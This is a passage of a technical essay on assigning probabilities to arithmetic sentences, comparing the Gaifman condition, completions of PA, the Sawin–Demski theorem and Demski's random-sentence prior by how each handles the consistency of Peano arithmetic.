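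The same calculation applies to Con(PA). Con(PA) implies Con(PA)(n), so by Bayes' theorem

P(Con(PA)|Con(PA)(n)) = P(Con(PA)) / (P(Con(PA)) + P(Con(PA)(n)|¬Con(PA)) · P(¬Con(PA))).

Suppose someone gives Con(PA) a probability of 50% and thinks that, if PA is inconsistent, a search through all proofs of up to n symbols has a 20% chance of missing the contradiction. If the search finds nothing, their probability for Con(PA) rises to 83%. For a coherent assignment over PA, the chance of missing it is 1, because all the probability it gives to inconsistency is on "contradictions" that no search could reach. Finding nothing therefore leaves its probability for Con(PA) unchanged.

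Shalizi anticipates this reply. He notes that Corfield, in his book on the philosophy of mathematics, gives up logical omniscience without explaining what should replace standard probability theory. He thinks a theory that is not closed under deduction is not what mathematicians have meant by probability for the past century. His demand for a replacement is fair. Mercier and colleagues suggest starting with only the requirement that someone who has learnt A and A → B can conclude B. Garrabrant and colleagues go much further. Their trading criterion for logical inductors applies to probabilities that change as proofs arrive, and they give an algorithm that satisfies it. I think whether to call the daily values probabilities is a question of terminology, as long as the criterion clearly determines which values are acceptable.

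### Four questions for every case

The results above suggest four questions to ask of any method that assigns probabilities to arithmetic.

1. What value does Con(PA) get, given PA? Coherence allows anything from 0 to 1, so the answer shows what the method adds to coherence. The Gaifman condition makes it 1, and positive probability for every consistent computably enumerable theory keeps it strictly between 0 and 1.

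2. Does PA itself get positive probability? If the method treats PA as background, the answer is yes by stipulation. If it starts from pure logic, positive probability for every consistent sentence is not enough, and without positive probability for PA the conditional may be undefined.

3. How computable is the prior? Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent prior over PA is computable. If a program could calculate one to any accuracy, another program could go through all sentences in order and choose either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything chosen so far above 0. The choices would form a complete theory that contains PA and that a program can decide, which contradicts the first incompleteness theorem. Approximating every probability from below is no easier, because a lower bound for ¬φ gives an upper bound for φ. The best a coherent prior over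 PA can be is limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues consider that of little use in practice, since no finite amount of calculation reveals how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

4. Does it learn from bounded instances? Fallenstein suggests that each new record pair of twin primes should slightly raise one's confidence that there are infinitely many. The counterpart for Con(PA) is that each verified Con(PA)(n) should raise its probability. No coherent prior over PA can do this, and a prior over pure logic loses the ability as soon as it conditions on Robinson arithmetic, which already proves every Con(PA)(n). Only a method that is still uncertain about some provable statements can learn in this way.

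## Gaifman and Snir: Con(PA) gets probability 1, and the prior cannot be defined in arithmetic

A coherent assignment over PA can be certain of every instance of Con(PA) and still doubt Con(PA). The Gaifman condition rules this out. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced it to connect the probability of a quantified sentence with the probabilities of its instances. For every formula φ(x), as n grows,

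P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ ... ∧ φ(n)).

Coherence alone makes the left side no greater than the right, because the universal sentence implies each of the conjunctions. The condition makes the two sides equal. Given PA, Con(PA) then follows in three lines:

1. For each number k, PA proves that k does not code a proof of 0=1, so this instance has probability 1.
2. PA proves every finite conjunction of these instances, so each conjunction has probability 1.
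3. The limit of 1, 1, 1, ... is 1, so P(Con(PA)) = 1.

Line 1 is true only if PA is consistent, because if some number k coded a proof of 0=1, even Robinson arithmetic (Q) would prove that k codes such a proof. Because the derivation assumes that PA is consistent, it gives no reason to believe Con(PA). The same three lines apply to the consistency sentence of standard set theory. It gets probability 1 if set theory is consistent and 0 if it is not, and we can't find out which without already knowing whether set theory is consistent.

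### The axioms of 1982

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, made the condition part of a general framework for learning from evidence. Their language consists of arithmetic plus finitely many empirical symbols, such as a predicate H(x) for "toss number x yields heads". A world settles what the empirical symbols mean, for instance which tosses yield heads. All worlds share the ordinary numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication. A probability on this language has to satisfy four axioms:

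- Sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds have the same probability.
- A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1.
- If φ and ψ are never true in the same world, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).
- The probability of "there is an x such that φ(x)" is the least upper bound of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its instances.

The fourth axiom is the Gaifman condition, stated for "there is" instead of "for every". The other three are the coherence rules with provability replaced by truth in every world, and this change alone determines the probability of Con(PA). Con(PA) contains no empirical symbol, so it has the same truth value in every world. Since it is true, the second axiom gives it probability 1. Every other sentence of pure arithmetic likewise gets 1 if true and 0 if false. Gaifman and Snir intended this, because they wanted to represent uncertainty about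 coins and physical processes and treated mathematics as the same in every world.

### Why the condition yields truth

Mercier and colleagues prove that if an assignment is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Basing coherence on provability therefore leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic once the Gaifman condition is added.

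Every sentence is equivalent to one with all its unbounded quantifiers at the front, and the proof is by induction on the number of these quantifiers.

If a sentence has no unbounded quantifiers, a finite calculation decides it, PA proves or refutes it accordingly, and coherence gives it the right value. Now suppose the assignment is right about all sentences with m unbounded quantifiers, and take a sentence "for every x, φ(x)" with m+1. Each instance φ(k) has only m, so the assignment is right about it. If the universal sentence is true, all its instances have probability 1, and so do their finite conjunctions. The probability of the universal sentence is the limit of the probabilities of these conjunctions, so it is also 1. If the universal sentence is false, some φ(k) has probability 0, so every conjunction that includes φ(k) has probability 0, and the limit is 0. A sentence that begins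 with "there is" is equivalent to the negation of one that begins with "for every", so the assignment is right about it too.

Con(PA) gets its probability at the first step of this induction, and the twin prime conjecture gets its probability at the second. For each k, the first step assigns 1 or 0 to the existential sentence "There is a pair of twin primes above k". The second step takes the limit over k. The conjecture therefore already has probability 1 or 0, although nobody knows which.

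The published argument needs two corrections. In the June 2026 text, the theorem's second condition is P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ)·P(ψ) for incompatible φ and ψ, but the proof requires a sum. With a product, P(φ)·P(¬φ) would have to equal 1, so every sentence would have probability 1. The proof also starts its induction from existential sentences because PA proves the true ones, but this doesn't cover the false ones, which PA need not refute. One example is ¬Con(PA), which gets probability 0 from the Gaifman condition.

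The induction uses very little of PA, because Q already decides every sentence without unbounded quantifiers. An assignment that is coherent over Q and satisfies the condition therefore gives probability 1 to every induction axiom, and so to all of PA.

### A definition of the probabilities would define truth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made two demands on inductive logic, the project of measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Its language should be rich enough to express the hypotheses of empirical science, and its probabilities should be accessible. He thought of an inductive logic as the design of a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues measure accessibility by how hard the probabilities are to define, with computability as the ideal. An assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition fails completely by this measure.

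A formula of arithmetic defines an assignment P if it determines, for each sentence and each n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. Suppose some formula defines an assignment that is coherent over PA and satisfies the condition. This assignment gives true sentences probability 1 and false sentences probability 0, so the approximation for n = 2, which is off by at most 1/4, is above 1/2 exactly when the sentence is true. Let T(x) be the formula "the approximation for the sentence with code x at n = 2 is above 1/2". Then T(x) holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences.

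By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no formula defines P. If one did, the sentence L from the proof of that theorem would state that its own probability is not 1, and neither 1 nor 0 would be correct for it.

Being undefinable in arithmetic is much worse than being uncomputable. An arithmetic formula can define any limit-computable assignment, any limit of limit-computable assignments, and so on for any finite number of limits. An assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition cannot be obtained by any finite number of these steps.

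According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman and Snir knew this and chose a narrower notion of definability. They call a probability definable if its values on elementary sentences can be defined in arithmetic. Elementary sentences combine simple empirical statements such as H(13) using "and", "or" and "not", and their probabilities determine all the others. For a fair coin, each sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, which a program can calculate. The fair-coin prior therefore counts as computable, even though the full prior gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1.

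Mercier and colleagues object that elementary sentences contain no arithmetic except the names of numbers. A definable prior in this sense represents only opinions about tosses, which defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. The objection seems too harsh for Gaifman and Snir's own questions. They show, for example, that a prior must be harder to define if it is to give positive probability to more of the hypotheses that are true in some world, and this result needs exactly their measure of difficulty. But the objection is decisive for Con(PA), because Con(PA) has no empirical part and the narrower notion therefore does not apply to it.

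Mercier and colleagues mention a compromise but reject it. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences with up to a fixed number of quantifiers, so one could require the prior to be definable only up to that limit. They reject this because a computable prior would then cover only sentences without unbounded quantifiers. But Con(PA) needs only one unbounded quantifier, and a program can approximate the Gaifman value of a universal sentence by guessing 1 and changing its guess to 0 if a search finds a counterexample. The program's guess is eventually right for every universal sentence, so the value of Con(PA) does not cause the difficulty. The difficulty arises when one assignment has to be right at every level of quantifier complexity, and the Sawin–Demski theorem shows that, for a limit-computable assignment, it already arises at the level above universal sentences.

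### Completions of PA and the order of the list

Mercier and colleagues get definable probabilities by dropping the Gaifman condition and keeping only coherence over PA. Limit-computable assignments then exist, and their results show that no more computable ones do. Their basic example applies the construction behind T⁺ and T⁻ to PA alone, going through a list of sentences and adding each one that the theory so far does not refute.

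If Con(PA) is first on the list, the construction adds it because PA does not refute it, and later rejects ¬Con(PA) because the extended theory refutes it. If ¬Con(PA) is first, the construction adds it for the same reason and later rejects Con(PA). The value of Con(PA) is therefore 1 or 0 depending on which sentence happens to be listed first.

Other sentences can settle the matter before Con(PA) or its negation comes up. For instance, if Con(PA+Con(PA)) comes first, the construction adds it, and Con(PA) follows. Even a natural ordering, such as by length, can lead the construction to accept the false sentence. In the notation used here, Con(PA) is ¬Prov(⌜0=1⌝), so Prov(⌜0=1⌝), which states that PA is inconsistent, is one symbol shorter. The construction therefore reaches Prov(⌜0=1⌝) first and accepts it, unless a still shorter sentence has already decided the question.

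The resulting theory contains "PA is inconsistent" along with "k does not code a proof of 0=1" for every ordinary k. The limit in the Gaifman condition for Con(PA) is therefore 1, but the probability of Con(PA) is 0, so the gap is as large as possible. A mixture that gives weight q to a completion with Con(PA) and 1 − q to one without it has a gap of 1 − q.

Mercier and colleagues use the construction to prove that limit-computable assignments exist, but do not recommend it as a prior. Conditioning can at least change a mixture, and the resulting probabilities are also limit-computable because they are ratios of limit-computable numbers. But someone still has to choose the weights. Demski's prior replaces the fixed list with random draws, so no single ordering determines the result.

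### Positive probability for every satisfiable sentence

Bayesian learning places another demand on priors. They should not give probability 0 to a possible hypothesis, because conditioning can never raise it. Gaifman and Snir call priors that do so dogmatic. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) study how far a prior can avoid dogmatism while satisfying the Gaifman condition. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. They call a prior strongly Cournot if it gives positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence with a model. The name refers to Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen.

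Such priors exist, because we can spread the weight over a list of models, one for each satisfiable sentence. But with arithmetic in the language, no strongly Cournot prior satisfies the Gaifman condition. Q has finitely many axioms, so Q ∧ ¬Con(PA) is a single sentence. The nonstandard model M of PA+¬Con(PA) satisfies it, so a strongly Cournot prior has to give it positive probability. However, Q proves of each ordinary number that it does not code a proof of 0=1. The sentence

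Q ∧ (Prf(0, ⌜0=1⌝) ∨ ... ∨ Prf(n, ⌜0=1⌝))

is therefore contradictory for every n and has probability 0. By the Gaifman condition, the limit of these probabilities is P(Q ∧ ¬Con(PA)), which must also be 0.

To avoid the clash, Hutter and colleagues weaken the requirement from strongly Cournot to Cournot, which means that the prior gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model. In a separating model, any two different functions that the language can name differ at some argument that it can also name, so a universal sentence can fail there only if it fails for a named object. In a model of Q, every name built from 0, successor, addition and multiplication refers to an ordinary number. M is therefore not separating, since Con(PA) fails in it without failing for any ordinary number. By the same argument, Q ∧ ¬Con(PA) has no separating model, so a Cournot prior may give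 it probability 0. To prove that a prior can be Cournot and also satisfy the Gaifman condition, Hutter and colleagues spread the weight over separating models only.

This solution depends on which names the language contains. Hutter and colleagues leave out the description operator, which forms names like "the x such that ...", because such names can refer to nonstandard numbers. For Con(PA), the troublesome name would be c, "the least number that codes a proof of 0=1, or 0 if there is none". In PA, "c does not code a proof of 0=1" is equivalent to Con(PA). If the condition ranges over all names, including c, then not all instances of Con(PA) are certain, and the derivation of P(Con(PA)) = 1 fails at its first line.

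If the instances could also use a name for the least number with each property, every coherent assignment over PA would satisfy the condition. PA proves that if any number has a property, there is a least one that has it, so "there is an x such that φ(x)" would have the same probability as its instance for the least such x. The condition rules out assignments only when the instances are limited to 0, 1, 2 and so on, as they are in Gaifman and Snir's version.

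### The case for and against the condition

That limitation has an obvious defence, because 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are. Someone who is certain of every instance of Con(PA) but gives the whole sentence probability 0.9 has doubts only about objects that are not ordinary numbers.

Mercier and colleagues describe similar motives in inductive logic. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain after every observation in an infinite sequence has been made. A more practical person may want a logic that covers only the countably many things we will ever encounter.

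The Gaifman condition also makes it possible to learn empirical hypotheses from evidence. Suppose "all ravens are black" has probability 0.01. If the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls to 0.01 as n grows, confidence in the hypothesis rises towards 1 as we see more black ravens. If that probability instead levels off at 0.02, confidence never rises above 0.01/0.02, or one half. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if the prior is Cournot and satisfies the Gaifman condition.

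Mercier and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that the first three axioms imply the condition whenever all worlds share a domain in which every object has a name. Suppose that exactly one toss in an endless sequence yields heads, and that each particular toss has probability 0 of being the one. This is possible because the third axiom requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many alternatives. "Some toss yields heads" then has probability 1, while "one of the first n tosses yields heads" has probability 0 for every n. Hutter and colleagues point out that, for separating models, the Gaifman condition is what secures additivity over infinitely many alternatives. The mistake does not affect the results about arithmetic, because those either assume the condition or follow from the truth values that all worlds share. But it means that a belief about which numbers exist is not enough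 to justify the condition, since one also has to want probabilities to add up over infinitely many cases.

The main argument against the condition is that it requires something no reasoner has. A mathematician may have checked a very large number of instances of Con(PA), but the limit depends on all of them. Once the condition supplies that limit for every formula, no uncertainty about arithmetic remains for a logical prior to measure. The argument about what "number" means seems sound as an account of what the right answers are, but it is much weaker as a rule for someone who must form opinions before knowing them.

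### The four questions

| | Gaifman condition | Completion of PA from a list | Mixture of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Con(PA), given PA | 1 | 1 or 0, depending on the list | Any value, depending on the weights |
| Positive probability for PA | Yes, if Q has it | Yes, by stipulation | Yes, by stipulation |
| Computability | No arithmetical definition | Limit-computable | Limit-computable with rational weights |
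| Learning from bounded instances | None once Q is certain | None | None |

The answer to the second question is unusually favourable to the Gaifman condition. A prior over pure logic that satisfies the condition gives PA positive probability whenever it gives the single sentence Q positive probability. Conditioning on Q preserves the condition, so the induction above gives every axiom of PA probability 1 given Q. Hence P(PA) = P(Q), and P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) = 1.

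On the fourth question, if a prior over pure logic satisfies the condition and gives Con(PA) a probability strictly between 0 and 1, conditioning on more and more instances of Con(PA) does raise that probability towards 1. But given Q, Con(PA) and all its instances have probability 1, so the initial doubt comes entirely from cases where Q is false and the symbols for addition and multiplication may mean something else. The instances are therefore evidence about how those symbols behave.

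## Sawin and Demski: a limit-computable prior that believes every true universal sentence disbelieves some true Π2 sentence

The Gaifman condition determines the probability of every arithmetic sentence, which is why no formula can define the result. To give Con(PA) probability 1, we could require only that every true universal sentence have probability 1. This much weaker condition also covers Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. A program can approximate the right value of each true universal sentence.

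Garrabrant and colleagues include this weaker demand, which they call Gaifman inductivity, in their list of desirable properties. As a reasoner sees more instances of a true universal sentence, and in the limit all of them, its confidence in the sentence should approach certainty.

Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California found that even this demand, together with "some plausible coherence properties", forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short, true Π2 sentences. Their result came out of a July 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released their technical report in 2014. In the abstract, quoted here from MIRI's *New report*, they grant that the demand might seem reasonable.

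### The proof

Suppose a program produces estimates P₁(φ), P₂(φ), ... for each sentence φ, and the estimates converge to P(φ). Assume two things about P:

- Every true universal sentence has probability 1.
- If a universal sentence has probability 1 and PA proves that φ is incompatible with it, then φ has probability 0.

The second assumption is a small part of coherence. Now choose a number ε between 0 and 1. A program computes the estimates, so the language of PA can describe them, and the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to

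for every m there is an n > m such that Pₙ(⌜G⌝) < ε.

G is a Π2 sentence, and it states that the estimates of its own probability fall below ε infinitely often. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose G is false. Then there is a stage m after which every estimate for G is at least ε. Let U be the sentence that states this for that particular m. U is universal and true.
2. By the first assumption, P(U) = 1.
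3. PA proves that U and G are incompatible, so by the second assumption P(G) = 0.
4. The estimates for G therefore converge to 0, and from some stage on they are all below ε. This contradicts step 1.
5. So G is true. The estimates fall below ε infinitely often, and their limit P(G) is at most ε.

Since ε can be as small as we like, this gives the "arbitrarily low" probabilities mentioned in the abstract. The sentences can be short even when ε is tiny. G has to describe the program and ε, but a number such as 1/10^100 takes only a few symbols to describe.

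A small change to the sentence brings its probability down to exactly 0. Let G₀ state that for every m ≥ 1 there is an n > m with Pₙ(⌜G₀⌝) < 1/m. If G₀ failed at some m, every later estimate would be at least 1/m, so P(G₀) would be at least 1/m. But the steps above would again give P(G₀) = 0, a contradiction. So G₀ is true, and its estimates come arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily late stages. Since they converge to P(G₀), P(G₀) = 0. This is slightly stronger than the claim in the abstract.

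Garrabrant and colleagues describe the theorem differently, as showing that four properties are incompatible: computable approximation, Gaifman inductivity, a very weak form of coherence, and non-dogmatism. Non-dogmatism means avoiding extreme probabilities for sentences without a proof or disproof. The incompatibility requires G₀, because a prior is dogmatic about a true sentence if it gives it probability 0, but not if it gives it 1/10^100.

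But if only proofs from PA count, non-dogmatism already conflicts with Gaifman inductivity, which would give Con(PA) probability 1 without a proof. The theorem adds something under a milder reading, close to the Cournot property of Hutter and colleagues, on which a prior must not give probability 0 to any sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers. This reading allows a prior to give Con(PA) probability 1 but not to give G₀ probability 0.

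Garrabrant and colleagues also cite Sawin and Demski as showing that the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation. Tarski's theorem implies the stronger result that this prior has no arithmetical definition, because the prior satisfies the full Gaifman condition.

### What happens when ε is 0.01

If ε = 0.01, G states that the estimates of its probability fall below 0.01 infinitely often. G is true, but its final probability is at most 0.01. If the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, then the false sentence ¬G, which states that the estimates eventually stay at or above 0.01, has a probability of at least 0.99.

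For each stage m, however, the sentence "some estimate after stage m is below 0.01" is true, and a finite search confirms it. A prior that gives probability 1 to what PA proves therefore gives probability 1 to each of these sentences. It also gives probability at least 0.99 to the claim that the low estimates eventually stop. This resembles the conflict in PA+¬Con(PA), but the disbelieved sentence has one more quantifier than Con(PA) and is about the prior's own estimates.

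In the first of two possible cases, the estimates settle strictly below 0.01, say at 0.004. Then there is a stage s after which every estimate is below 0.01. The sentence stating this for that particular s is universal and true, so it has probability 1. It immediately implies G, but G has probability 0.004. The prior is therefore incoherent, because a coherent prior never gives a sentence a lower probability than another sentence that implies it.

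The estimates might instead converge to 0.01 itself and keep dipping below it. Then there is no stage after which all of them are below 0.01, so the argument for incoherence does not apply. A coherent prior would have to do this for every choice of ε, with P(G) exactly equal to ε each time.

### No fully coherent prior meets the demand

No limit-computable prior that is coherent over PA gives probability 1 to every true universal sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues state this without proof, but it follows from the above.

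Suppose there were such a prior P. We choose each sentence or its negation in turn, keeping the joint probability of the choices above 0, as in the proof by Mercier and colleagues that no coherent prior over PA is computable. Because P is only limit-computable, a program has to make these choices provisionally and revise them as its estimates of P improve. The program can be designed so that each choice eventually settles. The resulting complete theory T contains PA and every true universal sentence, because their negations have probability 0 and so are never chosen.

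The assignment that gives 1 to the sentences in T and 0 to all others is coherent over PA and limit-computable, and it gives every true universal sentence probability 1. So its own version of G, with ε = 0.01, must have probability exactly 0.01. But the assignment takes only the values 0 and 1, so P cannot exist.

The Sawin–Demski theorem is therefore about priors that are only partly coherent. One prior that meets its assumptions gives every universal or existential sentence its truth value, and gives any other sentence 1 if PA proves it and 0 if not. A program can approximate this prior by searching for counterexamples, witnesses and proofs. If φ is incompatible with a true universal sentence, φ is false, so it gets 0, as the second assumption requires. But the prior also gives 0 to both many sentences and their negations, and it gives 0 to Con(PA) if we write it as a Π2 sentence by adding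 a redundant quantifier.

Keeping full coherence requires probabilities that are harder to compute. We can start from PA plus all true universal sentences and complete this theory in the usual way. A program can identify the true universal sentences only in the limit, and finding out what they refute takes a second limit. So coherence over PA alone requires one limit, and adding every true universal sentence requires two. No finite number of limits is enough for the full Gaifman condition.

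G may seem contrived, because it refers to the estimates of one particular program. The theorem gives no reason to expect low probabilities for a sentence like the twin prime conjecture, so it is weak evidence that such a prior would be wrong about interesting mathematics. It is a stronger objection to the prior as a standard of good reasoning, because every program that meets the assumptions has its own G.

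### Adding Con(PA) as an axiom

A limit-computable, coherent prior can give Con(PA) probability 1 without contradicting the theorem. The easiest way to get one is to treat Con(PA) as another axiom, either by completing PA+Con(PA) or by taking a limit-computable prior over PA that gives Con(PA) positive probability and conditioning on Con(PA).

For such a prior, the proof above fails at step 2. If G were false, U would be a true universal sentence, but it would not necessarily have probability 1. The prior assigns probability 1 to Con(PA) and its consequences, and U need not be one of them.

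The same question then arises for Con(PA+Con(PA)), which PA+Con(PA) neither proves nor refutes. A coherent prior can even assign probability 1 to Con(PA) and probability 0 to Con(PA+Con(PA)).

We could also add Con(PA+Con(PA)) and continue through all the theories PAₙ. Every pₙ from the product argument is then 1 by stipulation, but these axioms still don't settle whether PA_ω is consistent. More generally, suppose a program lists true axioms that include those of PA, and call the resulting theory S. S is consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(S), which is a true universal sentence. Therefore no program can list enough true axioms to make every true universal sentence certain.

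This makes the axiom a poor answer to the test, although nothing is technically wrong with it. The designer has to recognise that Con(PA) is true before adding it, without help from the prior. The designer then has to make another judgement of the same kind for Con(PA+Con(PA)).

Garrabrant and colleagues instead give up Gaifman inductivity. Their logical inductors cannot satisfy it because they are non-dogmatic, coherent in the limit and approximable by a program.

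### Had Gaifman and Snir already proved it?

Some readers have asked whether the theorem is a special case of Theorem 3.7 in Gaifman and Snir's 1982 paper. The tentative answer has been "probably not", and the difference between the frameworks supports this. Gaifman and Snir's probabilities give every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1, so none of them is limit-computable over the whole language. Sawin and Demski's theorem, by contrast, is about limit-computable probabilities that give a true sentence of pure arithmetic a value near 0.

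Sawin and Demski find a trade-off within arithmetic that resembles Gaifman and Snir's trade-off between how easily a prior can be defined and how many empirical hypotheses it gives non-negligible probability. In Sawin and Demski's result, the neglected hypothesis is a true sentence about the prior's own estimates.

### The four questions

Any prior that meets the weaker demand assigns Con(PA) probability 1 conditional on PA. The demand does not itself constrain the probability of PA, because most induction axioms are more complex than universal sentences. PA has positive probability here only because we have treated it as background.

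The prior can be limit-computable if it is only partly coherent, but not if it is fully coherent. Even the first case would do little to reassure Mercier and colleagues. They contrast limit-computable probabilities with large-sample statistics, where scientists trust results from finite data only if the rate of convergence is reasonable. A limit-computable prior comes with no such rate. For the G with ε = 0.01, we may see many estimates in a row on one side of 0.01 and still not know whether the next will be on the other side.

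A program could learn from bounded instances by giving a universal sentence the estimate n/(n+1) after checking n instances without finding a counterexample, and 0 once it finds one. Its estimate for Con(PA) would then rise towards 1 as it checks more possible proofs. But the demand concerns only the limit, so a program that keeps the estimate at 1 unless it finds a counterexample also satisfies it, even though its estimate for Con(PA) never changes.

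## Demski's prior: theories built from randomly drawn sentences

When we complete PA by going through a fixed list of sentences, the value of Con(PA) depends on which sentences come first. Demski's 2012 prior instead draws the sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely to be drawn.

Demski modelled it on Ray Solomonoff's prior for predicting sequences of bits, which feeds random bits to a universal computer and so favours sequences with short programs. One could number all sentences and let the nth bit stand for the truth value of the nth sentence. But Solomonoff's prior does not take into account that the bits represent sentences. After learning A, it would still give some probability to ¬A. Demski therefore built logic into the drawing process:

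1. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences likelier.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences kept so far. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

P(φ) is the chance that φ ends up among the kept sentences.

In Demski's version, a random grammar builds each sentence piece by piece, so each added symbol makes the sentence less likely to be drawn. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), a note from the workshop that Fallenstein reported on, uses a simpler rule that gives a sentence of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ.

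With probability 1, the kept sentences form a complete theory. For any sentence φ, if the kept sentences ever rule out φ, they imply ¬φ, so ¬φ stays consistent with them and the process keeps it when it is eventually drawn. If neither has been ruled out when one of them is drawn, the process keeps that one. The process therefore defines a probability distribution over complete theories, which makes P coherent.

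Any consistent sentence φ might be the first one drawn, so P(φ) is at least roughly 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of φ in bits. This lower bound is very weak for Con(PA). If the sentence takes 1,000 bits to write, the bound is about 10^−301.

### Approximating the lottery

No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because consistency is undecidable. To approximate P(φ), Demski runs the lottery many times and searches for contradictions for a limited time after each draw. A run ends when it keeps φ or ¬φ, and the next run gets a little more search time. The fraction of runs that end with φ converges to P(φ). Every contradiction has a finite proof, so longer searches miss fewer of them, and runs with undetected contradictions make up a shrinking share of the total.

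(The printed pseudocode has a slip: it looks at the last sentence drawn, even if the program has just discarded it. The comments in the code make the intention clear.)

P is therefore limit-computable, and Mercier and colleagues' complaint about such priors applies to it too.

Hahn also describes a finite version, for a mathematician who considers only a finite set of sentences. The lottery then stops when nothing is left to draw, and the values tend to a coherent limit as the set grows.

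### A toy calculation for Con(PA)

Suppose the theory already contains the axioms of PA when the drawing starts, and no sentence other than Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) affects which of the two is kept. Whichever is drawn first excludes the other. If Con(PA) has twice the weight of its negation, it is drawn first with probability 2/(2+1), so P(Con(PA)) = 2/3.

Which of them has more weight depends on how we write them. We abbreviate Prf(p, ⌜0=1⌝) as Prf(p) and suppose each extra symbol halves the weight.

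- Written as "no number is a proof", Con(PA) is ¬∃p Prf(p). Its opposite, ∃p Prf(p), is one symbol shorter, so Con(PA) gets 1/3.
- Written as "every number is not a proof", Con(PA) is ∀p ¬Prf(p). Its opposite, ¬∀p ¬Prf(p), is one symbol longer, so Con(PA) gets 2/3.

All four sentences are in the lottery at once:

| Sentence | What it states about PA | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| ∃p Prf(p) | Inconsistent | 4 |
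| ¬∃p Prf(p) | Consistent | 2 |
| ∀p ¬Prf(p) | Consistent | 2 |
| ¬∀p ¬Prf(p) | Inconsistent | 1 |

Together they give Con(PA) a probability of 4/9. Variants with extra pairs of negation signs in front don't change this, because they multiply both totals by the same factor. But Prf(p) abbreviates a long formula. If the check is simplest to write in the negative, as "p fails to be a proof", the same count gives 5/9.

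How much each symbol reduces a sentence's weight is also a free choice, and it has nothing to do with whether PA is consistent. Demski's language has seven kinds of sentence: equations, simple predicate statements, and sentences formed with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". If all seven were equally likely, a negation sign would divide the weight by 7, and the two-sentence calculations would give 1/8 and 7/8. Hahn considers a measure of length that always gives a sentence and its negation the same weight, which makes the toy value 1/2.

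### Other sentences that decide the matter

The real lottery will probably settle Con(PA) before it draws any of these four sentences, because many shorter sentences may imply Con(PA) or its negation. Reaching a particular 1,000-bit sentence takes about 2^1000 draws. By then the lottery has drawn a typical 900-bit sentence about 2^100 times, so it has almost certainly settled that sentence and everything that follows from it.

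Con(PA) follows from statements that stronger theories are consistent, such as Con(PA+Con(PA)) or the consistency of standard set theory. Suppose we add Con(PA+Con(PA)) and its negation, with weight 1 each, to the toy example with weights 2 and 1. Three of the five units of weight are now on sentences that imply Con(PA), and one is on its negation. The remaining unit is on ¬Con(PA+Con(PA)), which leaves Con(PA) undecided, so the odds return to 2 to 1 if it is drawn. The probability of Con(PA) therefore rises from 2/3 to 3/5 + 1/5 × 2/3 = 11/15, or about 0.73.

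Statements that weaker theories are inconsistent imply ¬Con(PA). But PA proves that every finite set of its own axioms is consistent, so a statement such as "Robinson arithmetic is inconsistent" can never enter a theory that contains PA. Only weaker theories with infinitely many axioms can matter. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann described a suitable one in 2013. Their theory is a list of axioms that includes the nth batch of PA's axioms only once a certain enormous calculation on n has finished. The calculation always finishes, so the list contains all of PA. But PA cannot prove this, and the consistency of the list is a strictly weaker claim than Con(PA). If we add the claim that the list is consistent and its negation to the original toy example, again with weight 1 each, the probability of Con(PA) falls to 8/15, or about 0.53. With both pairs present, it is 64/105,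 or about 0.61.

Neither Demski nor Hahn estimates the net effect of all such sentences, and nobody seems to know even its direction. There are infinitely many on each side, and no program can sort them, because that would require deciding which sentences PA proves.

Hahn describes another oddity, which he credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose we have 10^100 logically unrelated statements φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each as likely to be drawn as its negation, and we learn that exactly 90% of them are true. Each should then have probability 0.9. But the random draw settles the statements with short names first, each by what amounts to a fair coin toss. It runs out of false statements only after about 2 × 10^99 tosses, and must then make the rest true. So φ(1) gets a probability of about 0.5. A mathematician might similarly trust PA because most axiom systems of its kind have turned out to be sound.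 In this prior, such a general fact would have little influence on a statement short enough to be drawn early.

### Whether PA gets positive probability

The toy example assumed PA from the start. For P(PA+Con(PA)|PA), the random process must start from pure logic and reach PA through the sentences it draws, and at every stage it has kept only finitely many sentences.

In the language of arithmetic, the random drawing can exclude PA at any stage, because no consistent sentence implies all of PA. Suppose the conjunction F of the sentences kept so far contains some basic arithmetic and is consistent with PA. PA together with F proves Con(F), but F alone does not. The process can therefore draw and keep ¬Con(F), which excludes PA. PA has positive probability only if the chances of excluding it at successive stages shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Demski does not prove that this sum is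 finite.

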